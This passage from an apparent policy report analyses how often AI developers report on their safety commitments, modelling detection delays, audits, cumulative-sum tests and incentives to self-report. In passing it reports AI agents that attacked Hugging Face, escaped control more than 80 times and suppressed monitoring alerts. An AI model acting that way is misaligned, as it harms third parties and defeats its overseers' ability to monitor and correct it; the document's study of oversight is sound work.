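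The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

Even this plan would not have shown whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge, because the department wanted to know how much compute went into training powerful models, not how much a company gave to safety research. Still, an official who knew the company's total compute would have had one of the two figures needed to check the pledge.

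### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their own schedules

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause and adding two kinds of document. It said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, what threats they pose and how well its safeguards address them. In some cases, outside experts would review the report with few or no redactions. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's public goals for safety work. Anthropic treats these goals as nonbinding and will grade its own progress on them.

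Risk Reports have an advantage over reports tied to releases because they can cover models that Anthropic uses internally. But the interval of three to six months between them is loose. If one came out on January 1, outsiders could not call the next one late until July. The grades Anthropic gives itself are also weak evidence, although dated goals let readers notice when the company quietly drops one.

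OpenAI's framework of September 16, 2026 instead ties publication to incidents. Its track for incidents that affect third parties is slower, although these are the cases in which outsiders most need a prompt warning. OpenAI may need the extra time to contact the victim and avoid exposing an unrepaired weakness, but it can warn the victim privately before publishing.

The public can read both companies' disclosures, an improvement on California's confidential summaries. But neither company promised to report regularly how much compute its safety work receives.

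### The White House Accord

The September 2026 accord had no deadlines until officials met the signatories on December 3 and set some, as CNA (2026) reports. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. It is also to announce by then a process for introducing controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

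The companies did not set a date for finishing an audit or an interval for repeating one. If a company hires its auditor on December 31, the board committee may meet only a month later, so the committee's first review will probably depend on what the company's own team reports. The signatories could also use quite different methods. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards.

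The auditors and the internal team report to the board committee. The four commitments do not require the company to publish those reports or send them to the government, so the committee might learn of a lapse quickly without the public learning of it.

In October, CNA reported that a new federal task force would develop a separate channel for companies to send the government early warnings and notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". These reports would again depend on a company noticing an event. The administration established the task force at its first meeting, on October 15, for a term of 120 days. Unless the administration extends it, the term will end around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last milestone and probably before any auditor has finished a thorough audit.

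### Which promises the schedules leave out

Reporting schedules cover promises about compute least well. None of the laws now in force requires a developer to disclose how much compute its safety work receives, so a developer could repeat OpenAI's shortfall and still file every report on time. Newsom's panel would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would help enforce a cap on such work, but it would not show whether a company had kept a pledge to give compute to safety research.

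The schedules also don't cover Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. California's quarterly summaries come closest because they concern internal use. But Anthropic would have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, not report the dates on which training ended and research use began.

Reporting schedules cover testing better, mostly around the time of release. In California, a large developer's release report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can redact trade secrets and sensitive details if it describes the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. But if a company skips a test it promised to run during training, the release report may be the first document in which anyone could notice.

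Whether a deployment requires a report largely depends on whether the product counts as a new model. California requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If a developer decides that an update runs on an existing model, no new report is due, which leaves room for disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think.

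In the table below, "compute" means promises about the share of computing power that goes to safety work. Incident reports can reveal any kind of broken promise, but only if the lapse leads to a reportable incident.

| Schedule | Type | When due | Who may read it | Who checks it | Promises left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summaries | Scheduled | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State officials with a need to know | No duty to review | Compute; public releases |
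| California: release reports | Event | By the day of release | Public, with redactions | No routine check; Attorney General can sue | Compute; internal deployment |
| California: incidents | Event | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | State; anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | State office must review | All three, unless an incident follows |
| New York: incidents | Event | 72 hours, from 2027 | State | State | All three, unless an incident follows |
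| EU code: Model Reports | Event, then scheduled | At release; every six months for the most capable models | AI Office; summaries at most for the public | AI Office can investigate | Compute |
| EU code: incidents | Event, then scheduled | Two to 15 days; updates every four weeks | AI Office | AI Office can investigate | All three, unless an incident follows |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Scheduled | Yearly, voluntary | Public | No audit | Compute; most individual tests and releases |
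| US Commerce proposal (never in force) | Scheduled | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Department could ask questions | Compute; release decisions |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Scheduled | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions | Outside experts in some cases | Compute |
| OpenAI: misalignment reports | Event | After an incident; slower if third parties are affected | Public | No routine outside check | All three, unless an incident follows |
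| White House Accord: board review | Scheduled once | By January 31, 2027 | Board committee | Internal team and external auditor | Compute |

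## How the reporting interval affects the time to detection

The time to detect a lapse depends on the interval between reports or audits, the chance that any one of them reveals the lapse, and how long people take to deal with what they receive. Monthly reports therefore do not necessarily lead to earlier detection than a yearly audit.

### The average delay

Call each report or audit a check, and suppose that checks come every T months. A lapse begins at a random moment and continues until someone finds it, so the average wait for the next check is half an interval, or T/2. Suppose also that each check has the same chance p of revealing the lapse, whatever happened at earlier checks. Finding it then takes 1/p checks on average, just as rolling a six with a die takes six throws on average. Every check after the first adds a full interval, and there are 1/p − 1 of these on average. Handling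 time, L, is the time people need to write up, send and read the findings. The total is:

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2) + L

If L is zero, monthly reports that each have a 10% chance of revealing a lapse take an average of 9.5 months to reveal it. Yearly audits that each have an 80% chance take 9 months. If the chance per monthly report rises to 30%, the average delay falls to 2.8 months. These chances are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

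| Check | Chance per check | Average delay | Time to find 90% of lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | 10% | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Monthly report | 30% | 2.8 months | 6.5 months |
| Quarterly report | 30% | 8.5 months | 19.5 months |
| Six-monthly report | 30% | 17 months | 39 months |
| Yearly audit | 80% | 9 months | 19.5 months |
| Yearly audit | 100% | 6 months | 11 months |

Monthly reports detect a violation sooner, on average, than the 80% audit once each report's chance of revealing it exceeds about 10.5%. A chance of about 15% is enough to match a yearly audit that never misses anything, because even a perfect audit can't detect a violation before its scheduled date. When the chance per report, p, is small, the average delay is roughly T/p, where T is the reporting interval, so halving the interval shortens the delay about as much as doubling the chance.

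Screening for disease involves the same trade-off between frequency and accuracy. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening of College Campuses in the United States* simulated an 80-day term at a college of 5,000 students. Screening every three days with a test that catches 70% of infections resulted in 379 infections, compared with 1,118 for weekly screening with a test that catches 90%. The formula gives average delays of 2.8 and 4.3 days for these two schedules. Ranking the six schedules for which the paper gives totals by average delay produces the same order as ranking them by number of infections. A review, *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, describes a study by Larremore and colleagues that similarly concluded that frequency and fast results matter more than the sensitivity of the test.

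This is encouraging for frequent reports, but developers write their own self-reports, whereas infected students do not fill in their own test results. The simulation also seems to give each test an independent chance of detecting an infection, which is the assumption most likely to fail for self-reports.

When audits and self-reports have similar average delays, handling time can determine which is faster. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes "rapid assurance" reviews, a quick and limited form of audit, that still take six to eight weeks. If a yearly audit takes two months to produce its findings, its average delay rises from 9 to 11 months. Monthly reports that each have a 10% chance of detection and are read within a week would then be faster, at about 9.7 months. Self-reports can also be slow to handle. In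 the Medicare case, 29 days passed between the first known record inside OpenAI and the email to the Australian agency.

### When every report misses the same lapse

The formula assumes that each report has an independent chance of revealing a lapse. In practice, the same people often write each report from the same records, so whatever hid a lapse in one report will probably hide it in the next.

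Even a mild version of this problem lengthens the delay. Suppose that half of all lapses are easy to spot and half are hard, and that a monthly report has a 50% chance of revealing an easy one and a 10% chance of revealing a hard one. The average chance is still 30%, but the easy lapses take an average of 1.5 months to detect and the hard ones 9.5. The overall average is 5.5 months, compared with 2.8 if every lapse had a 30% chance.

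Now suppose that developers leave 40% of lapses out of every report. For those lapses, p is zero and the delay has no limit. Reporting more often does not help, because every report omits them. The other 60% are still detected in 2.8 months on average, so an outsider who saw only the reported lapses would conclude that the system detected lapses quickly.

A developer may omit an incident from a self-report to conceal it, or because it doesn't yet know about it, as with OpenAI in the 54 days before its first known record of the Medicare breach.

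Adding a yearly audit makes it possible to detect the lapses that the reports omit. If each monthly report has a 30% chance of revealing a lapse it covers and each audit has an 80% chance of finding any lapse, the 60% of lapses that the reports cover take an average of 2.8 months to detect and the other 40% take 9, for an overall average of about 5.3 months. The true figure is nearer 5, because the audit sometimes finds a lapse before the reports do. Using both is much faster than using the audit alone, which takes 9 months on average, and unlike using the reports alone, it eventually detects every lapse.

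With these numbers, one extra audit a year shortens the average time to detection slightly more than any number of extra reports. Moving from monthly to weekly reports lowers the average from 5.3 months to 4, on the generous assumption that each report still has a 30% chance of revealing a lapse. Instant reports would lower it only to 3.6 months, because lapses omitted from the reports still can't be found before the audit. Keeping monthly reports but holding the same audit twice a year lowers it to 3.5 months.

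That result assumes the audit is as likely to find lapses omitted from the company's reports as any others. A company that hides something from its reports may well hide it from auditors too. If the audit's chance of finding those lapses drops to 40%, they take 24 months on average to detect, and the combined figure rises to 11.3 months. Detection time then depends more on what the auditors can see than on the reporting or audit interval.

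The 40% is also illustrative. Companies admitted none of the seven alleged lapses in the earlier table, but seven cases are too few to replace the 40% with a measured figure. Even if companies admitted a third of their lapses, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no admissions in seven cases.

### Lapses that end before the check

This section has so far assumed that a lapse continues until someone finds it, but many would end sooner. For example, a company might switch off a safeguard for two weeks, or release a model and run the promised tests two weeks late.

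A point-in-time audit shows only the conditions on the days of the visit. A one-day annual visit has a 14 in 365 chance, or about 4%, of falling within a given two-week lapse. An auditor present during the lapse may still miss it, and with the 80% chance of detection used above, the overall chance of catching it falls to about 3%. To visit during every two-week lapse, the auditor would have to come every 14 days, or about 26 times a year.

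Shorter lapses are even harder to detect. If Anthropic waited nine days before research use instead of the promised 14, the lapse would last five days, and a yearly one-day visit would have a 1.4% chance of falling within it.

A look-back audit also examines stored records from the year since the last visit, so its chance of finding a lapse does not depend on how long the lapse lasted. If each type of audit has an 80% chance of detecting a lapse within the period it examines, the look-back audit finds 80% of two-week lapses and the one-day visit finds 3%.

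The gain is more in the number of lapses found than in speed. The average wait is still about six months, by which time the lapse is over and the auditor can only ask the company to repair the damage, for example by running the tests it skipped. The other 20% may never be found. Auditors who miss a continuing lapse can still catch it at the next audit, but they have only one chance to find a finished lapse if each audit goes back no further than the last visit. The same distinction applies to company reports. A monthly report that covers only the day of filing would miss more than half of all two-week lapses, while for a report on the whole month the company at least has to choose between admitting them and leaving them out.

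Auditors looking back over a year must also choose what to read, because a frontier developer produces far more records than they can examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors question the staff of AI companies about work done largely by AI, to find out whether any responsible person understands it, and includes a calculation of the sample size needed. If 25% of this work would fail an audit, nine audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits.

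The paper states that the same arithmetic applies to test records, as long as the auditor picks them at random and the failures are independent. Either condition can be false. Suppose that one of a company's 20 teams is responsible for all the failures, and that the auditor takes all 45 records from five of the teams. The chance that those five include the responsible team is 25%, far below the expected 90% chance of finding a failure. Sampling is also much better at finding repeated failures than single ones. To have a 90% chance of finding a single bad record among 1,000, the auditor has to read 900.

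### Finding a shortfall in noisy figures

For some promises, a single report, even an honest one, can't reveal a lapse. If a company promises 20% of its compute to safety work, the share will fall below 20% in some weeks as training runs start and stop. One week at 16% may be normal variation, but if the share stays at 17% for ten weeks, the company has probably cut safety's share.

Suppose that the weekly figures average 20% when the company keeps its promise, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 17% and 23%. Then the true share drops permanently to 17%. An outsider who receives the weekly figures could raise an alarm whenever one falls below a set limit. To keep false alarms to about one in 335 weeks, or six and a half years, she would have to set the limit at 11.75%. At a true share of 17%, a weekly figure falls below that limit only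 4% of the time, so she would take 25 weeks on average to detect the drop.

Such a rule wastes data because it forgets each week as soon as the next arrives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods for noticing changes, calls this "information loss". The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the shortfalls. It works like this:

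1. Each week, subtract the reported share from 20 to get the shortfall.
2. Subtract an allowance of half a standard deviation, here 1.5 points, so that ordinary variation does not build up.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Sound the alarm when the total passes a threshold of four standard deviations, here 12 points.

The table applies these steps to eight invented weekly figures, which average 16.9%.

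| Week | Reported share | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 14% | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 20% | −1.5 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 18% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 15% | 3.5 | 13.0 (alarm) |

No single week here comes close to 11.75%, and in week 6 the company reports exactly what it promised, but the running total still passes 12 in week 8. Eight weeks is also about the average. At a true share of 17%, the shortfall is 3 points a week. The allowance removes half of it, and the remaining 1.5 points a week take eight weeks to add up to 12. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a table of exact values, which gives an average of 8.4 weeks for this case and one false alarm per 335 weeks when nothing is wrong.

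Now suppose the company reports only a quarterly average. Averaging 13 weeks shrinks the standard deviation from 3 points to 3/√13, or 0.83. To keep false alarms at one in 335 weeks, or about one in 26 quarters, the limit has to be 18.5%. A full quarter at 17% will fall below that limit 97% of the time. But the average arrives only after the quarter ends, and a drop that begins partway through a quarter is averaged with normal weeks. For a drop that begins at a random time, the average delay is 13 weeks.

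The advantage of weekly figures depends on the size of the drop. The delays below are in weeks, and all three methods have the same false-alarm rate.

| True share falls to | Single weekly figures | Cumulative sum of weekly figures | Quarterly averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5% | 82 | 27 | 26 |
| 17% | 25 | 8 | 13 |
| 14% | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 8% | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Weekly reporting detects the smallest drop no sooner than quarterly averages do, because the outsider needs about half a year of data either way. For the largest drop, checking each week's figure on its own works as well as the cumulative sum. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) shows more generally that this single-figure test performs extremely well when changes are large. The cumulative sum is worth using for moderate, persistent shortfalls. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event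 Data* (2025) gives a real example using records of escalator faults and repairs. A version of the cumulative sum had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while the single-figure test never raised one.

Outsiders also have to receive the weekly figures every week. Suppose the company collects them weekly but sends them in quarterly batches. The total passes the threshold after about 8 weeks, but outsiders can't see this for another 6 weeks on average. The resulting delay of about 14 weeks is no shorter than with a plain quarterly average.

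These results assume that the drop is sudden and permanent, that the weekly figures follow a normal distribution, that the outsider knows their usual mean and spread, and that each week's figure is independent of the previous week's. Independence is doubtful for compute, because a large training run can occupy much of a company's hardware for weeks, which would lower the safety share throughout and set off false alarms. The outsider could widen the allowance or ask for a calendar of training runs, but either step would take time to get right.

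The test also assumes that the figures are true. A company that knows the rule can report 20% every week to keep the running total near zero. It could also make the evidence less precise. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that overstated its results and based them on a smaller sample, which widened the margin of error. Under every fixed audit schedule they tried, the auditor missed the overstatement unless it also required a minimum sample size.

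### False alarms

A regulator would track more than one indicator, perhaps ten at each of five developers. False-alarm rates add up when several tests run side by side. SAS uses this rule to combine tests for upward and downward changes. With 50 independent indicators, each set to one false alarm in 335 weeks (about six and a half years), the regulator would face a false alarm about every seven weeks.

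That is nearly eight false alarms a year. If one genuine lapse a year also sets off an alarm, only about one alarm in nine is real. After looking into eight false alarms, officials may investigate the ninth alarm less carefully. Each inquiry also takes up the time of the developer's staff.

The regulator can reduce false alarms by raising the thresholds, but it would then take longer to detect real changes. To get back to one false alarm in 335 weeks across all 50 indicators, it would have to raise each threshold from four standard deviations to nearly eight. The average time to notice a drop from 20% to 17% would then rise from 8 weeks to about 16. Burnat and Davidson found the same trade-off in their simulation. In one case, a correction for repeated testing lengthened the average time to detection from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

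### Staff time and unread reports

Frequent checks also take time from the people who prepare them. Gomez and colleagues report that formal internal audits often take several weeks and that quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. They also warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits come too often. Part of the work falls to a developer's safety teams, who have to sit through interviews and gather documents when they could be testing models.

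Self-reports take less work than audits, but they still take some. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if developers have to report every new internal use of their models, the changes may come so often that developers rush the reports or fill them in improperly. A rushed report is less likely to reveal a lapse. If halving the interval also halves the chance that each report reveals the lapse, the average time to detection rises slightly, for example from 2.8 months with monthly reports that each have a 30% chance to 3.1 months with twice-monthly reports that each have a 15% chance.

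Handling time, which appears in the formula as a fixed number, grows once reports arrive faster than officials can study them. Suppose an office can study four reports a month and eight developers each send one a month. After a year the office has 48 unread reports, and the newest will wait another year. With quarterly reports, the same office would receive eight every three months and have time for twelve, so it would not fall behind.

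In April 2020, a new policy of testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities overloaded English laboratories and delayed results. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled this effect with data from a laboratory in Cambridge. In the model, shortening the interval between tests to five days overwhelmed the laboratory, and keeping demand slightly below capacity prevented more infections than exceeding it.

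Officials can skim reports to keep a backlog from raising L, but skimming lowers p. California's quarterly summaries, which nobody is required to review, carry this risk.

### Choosing an interval

Nuclear inspectors base the interval between inspections on how quickly the harm could occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect countries that divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) explains that the agency derives its deadlines for detection from the "conversion time", an estimate of how long a given form of material would take to turn into a weapon. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency inspects often enough, by its own estimate, to discover a diversion before anyone could finish building a weapon. It aims for a 90–95% chance of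 detection for the most sensitive material.

This approach needs a high chance of detection at each inspection, because the agency cannot count on a second try. Monthly reports that each have a 30% chance of revealing a lapse detect it after 2.8 months on average, but one lapse in ten stays hidden for more than 6.5 months. If harm could follow within three months, that average would not ensure detection in time.

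Some broken AI safety commitments can cause harm much faster than others. A safety team that is short of compute for a quarter loses research time, but a quarterly figure would reveal the shortfall while the company could still make up some of the lost time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, too quickly for any scheduled report to have caught the attack in time. For lapses that fast, outsiders need reports triggered by specific events, or they have to rely on the company's own monitoring.

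*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors re-examine each subject as often as it changes, and that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts supporting them no longer hold. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between yearly audits. A yearly audit might still be frequent enough for checking how a board committee works, since that changes slowly.

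*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers send a regulator a report every quarter. To save writers and readers work, the report could largely repeat the previous one if the developer had not started using any new high-risk systems internally. If something significantly undermined the safety case, which is the developer's argument that using a system internally is acceptably safe, the developer would have to send a comprehensive update within 14 days. The regulator would not have to wait for the next quarterly report, but this update, like other event-triggered reports, relies on the developer to notice the event.

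## Why a developer would report its own lapse

Whether a developer reports a lapse it has noticed depends partly on what it expects to lose by admitting the lapse and by hiding it. The calculations so far left this out by treating the share of lapses missing from a company's reports as fixed. Economists have studied the choice to self-report since the 1980s, mostly in the case of polluting factories. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm that faces both a limit on pollution and a duty to report it, with imperfect enforcement of each.

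### The reporting condition

The standard result comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, someone who has done something harmful can admit it and pay a penalty r. If he stays silent, the authority examines him with probability p, and if it finds out what he did, he pays a larger penalty s. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will admit the act when:

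r ≤ p × s

Suppose a developer loses four times as much if a lapse is discovered as it does by admitting it. The developer then gains by admitting the lapse if the chance of discovery, p, is above 25%. If p is 15%, the average loss from hiding the lapse is only 0.6 times the loss from admitting it. Here p is the chance that anyone ever finds the lapse, not the chance per report used in the previous section, and it has to allow for examiners' mistakes. An auditor who checks a random 30% of a company's commitments and spots 80% of the lapses among them has a 24% chance of finding a given lapse, which is just below the 25% threshold. A company that dislikes risk would admit at a somewhat lower chance, because admission replaces an uncertain loss with a known one.

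In the model, self-reporting saves effort because the authority need not examine people who have already confessed. But Kaplow and Shavell show that the best rate of examination for everyone else can be higher or lower than it would be without self-reporting. The economist Arun Malik, in an independent analysis published in 1993, also found that it may be higher. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several offences, they find that the authority should most often examine people who claim to have done nothing wrong. For AI developers, this means that a report of no lapses deserves more checking than a report that admits one.

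Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people often fail to report their own violations in practice because the discount for admission may be too small, they may not realise they have broken a rule, or they may know that they are unlikely to be caught. xAI insisted that its limit on lying did not cover coding models, which might be a failure to recognise a lapse or a convenient reading of the rule.

### Voluntary promises

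Voluntary promises give a developer little reason to admit a lapse. Without outside checks, the lapse is unlikely to be discovered. Admitting it can also do almost as much damage as having it discovered when the company has only its reputation to lose, because the headline is much the same whether the news comes from the company or a journalist. If admission does 90% as much damage as discovery, the developer gains by admitting the lapse only when the chance of discovery is above 90%.

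*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reputational damage and lawsuits among the reasons developers may hesitate to report safety problems. It adds that a developer may not want to take these risks unless its competitors do too. If only one company admits a lapse, it can look less careful than its rivals.

The condition might help explain why all five self-reports among the cases described earlier concerned incidents rather than alleged breaches of promises. When an AI agent enters someone else's computer system, the victim may find traces of it, so discovery is more likely than for a shortfall in an internal budget. But several of the companies accused of breaking promises denied it, which would also explain the pattern.

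### Whether frequent reports deter lying

Frequent reporting might itself make companies more honest. A company that hides a lapse for a year has to lie once if it reports yearly, but twelve times if it reports monthly. If each false report is a separate offence, the penalty for getting caught grows with every report.

Suppose that admitting a lapse costs a developer $10 million, while having it discovered costs $40 million plus $5 million for each false report. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is 15%, and that any discovery comes after the year's last report. With one report a year, hiding the lapse costs an average of 15% of $45 million, or $6.75 million, so lying is cheaper than admitting it. With monthly reports, hiding it costs an average of 15% of $100 million, or $15 million, so admitting it is cheaper. Six reports a year are enough to make honesty cheaper. If the chance of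 discovery is only 5%, however, it takes 33 reports, and if the chance is zero, no number of reports is enough.

More reports may also raise the chance of discovery, because they involve more staff and give an auditor more dated statements to compare with other records. The gain is small if one person copies the same figure from the same spreadsheet every month, since the reports will all match.

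Frequent reporting discourages the first lie, but it can also make a company that has already lied less likely to confess. At the first report, the company in this example would lose $10 million by admitting the lapse and $45 million if it lied and was found out, so it should admit the lapse if the chance of discovery is above 22%. After three false reports, admission costs $25 million because the company has to confess to the lies as well, and discovery after a fourth lie costs $60 million. If the company considers only the fourth report, it gains by confessing only if the chance of discovery is above 42%.

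All of this assumes that hiding a lapse requires a false statement. A developer asked for a general summary of its safety work can leave out a skipped test without writing anything untrue. If a form requires the developer to state whether it ran each promised test by its due date, the developer must either admit the lapse or lie.

### Evidence from American polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to change these incentives. Its Audit Policy lowers punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them.

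The results of self-policing depend on the firm. In a 2008 working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied facilities that had committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. In the version published in 2011, they concluded that firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves did improve their compliance, which suggested that regulators had been right to go easier on them.

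Outside pressure also seems to matter. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. She found that firms kept their promises to police themselves under certain conditions, and that monitoring them worked better than warning them. This fits the reporting condition, because monitoring raises the chance of discovery, while a warning mostly reminds a firm of the penalty.

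These studies measured how firms behaved after disclosing a violation, not how many violations they failed to disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) came closer to that question by comparing the violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they were more likely than the others to concern reporting and less likely to concern emissions. This doesn't prove that firms hid serious violations, because careful firms may have fewer of them to disclose. But it is a reason not to assume that a company that discloses many minor violations would also disclose a serious one.

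### Penalties in California and under the Accord

Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework and lies about it can be fined more than one that only breaks it. A materially false statement about compliance is a separate violation, with the same $1 million maximum. The law does not reduce the penalty for developers that admit a lapse, although the Attorney General can decide not to sue.

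At the maximum penalties, a developer that admits a breach pays $1 million, and one that denies it and gets caught pays $2 million. Counting only the fines, admitting the breach is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the developer repeats the denial in four quarterly reports and a court counts each as a violation, the total rises to $5 million and the threshold falls to 20%. But a company would probably worry more about lost customers or a delayed product than about fines of this size.

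The White House Accord adds no fine. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles". A signatory that breaks its promises risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit under another law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents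 had escaped.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. If the state wins on this point, a misleading assurance about safety could be expensive even if nobody can enforce the underlying promise.

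The suit is also about disclosure. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a California Department of Justice investigation. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

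OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state pleads its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

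Other developers could draw opposite lessons from the case. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself, and Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyer might conclude that a developer's admissions can be used as evidence against it. But the state also complains that OpenAI withheld the details, so the lawyer could equally conclude that a partial admission is the worst choice.

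### Reports from employees

Employees who might report a lapse can raise the chance of discovery without any new audit, which gives the company a reason to report first even if none of them ever does. Suppose that outside checks have a 15% chance of finding a lapse, and that five employees know about it, each with an independent 3% chance of telling the authorities. The overall chance of discovery is then 27%, above the 25% threshold at which admission became worthwhile in the first example. With ten such employees it is 37%.

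A threat from the company can silence all employees at once, so their decisions are not really independent. The equity clause in OpenAI's former exit agreements is an example of such a threat. California's SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

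An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who sees how the company divides its chips. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures, although employees exposed both the compute shortfall and the rushed testing of GPT-4o through the press.

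Bonta's office is looking for such reports. When it announced the suit, it asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

### Leniency for prompt admission

A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering the penalty for admission, and a discount of the right size does not excuse the lapse. Suppose again that a hidden lapse has a 15% chance of being discovered and that discovery costs the company $40 million, ignoring any extra penalty for false reports. Hiding the lapse then costs the company $6 million on average. If the regulator lowers the cost of admission from $10 million to just under $6 million, the company does better to confess, but it has almost as much reason as before to avoid the lapse. If admission costs nothing, any company willing to confess can break its promises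 without penalty.

The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police know little and small when they already have a strong case. For a developer, the largest discount could end once a victim, an employee or an auditor reports the lapse.

Regulators control only part of the cost of admitting a lapse. If $8 million of the $10 million is lost business, admitting the lapse would still cost $8 million with the fine waived, more than the $6 million average cost of hiding it. The company would admit the lapse only if the chance of discovery rose above 20%. Confidential reporting could reduce the lost business, but it would also keep the public from learning of the lapse. Kolt and colleagues propose a compromise in which other developers and outside experts see some reports without the company's name,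 while the government sees the name.

The EPA's conditions would carry over fairly well to AI. A developer could get a lower fine only if it reported promptly and corrected the lapse, for example by running the skipped test and withdrawing the model until it passed. It would still have to compensate anyone it had harmed. The deadline for reporting might be 15 days after the first internal record of the lapse, which OpenAI's email about Medicare would have missed. The regulator could also reduce the fines for earlier false reports if the company corrected all of them at once, so that a company that had lied would still have a reason to confess. Toffel and Short's results suggest giving less leniency to companies with poor records.

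Low fines for a lapse can work well when developers also have a duty to report it. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, tried to explain why many firms obey pollution limits despite small expected penalties for breaking them. In their model, firms must report their own violations, and lower fines for breaking the limit can lead more firms to comply. A likely reason is that firms report more truthfully when fines are lower, and a regulator that knows about a violation can order the firm to end it.

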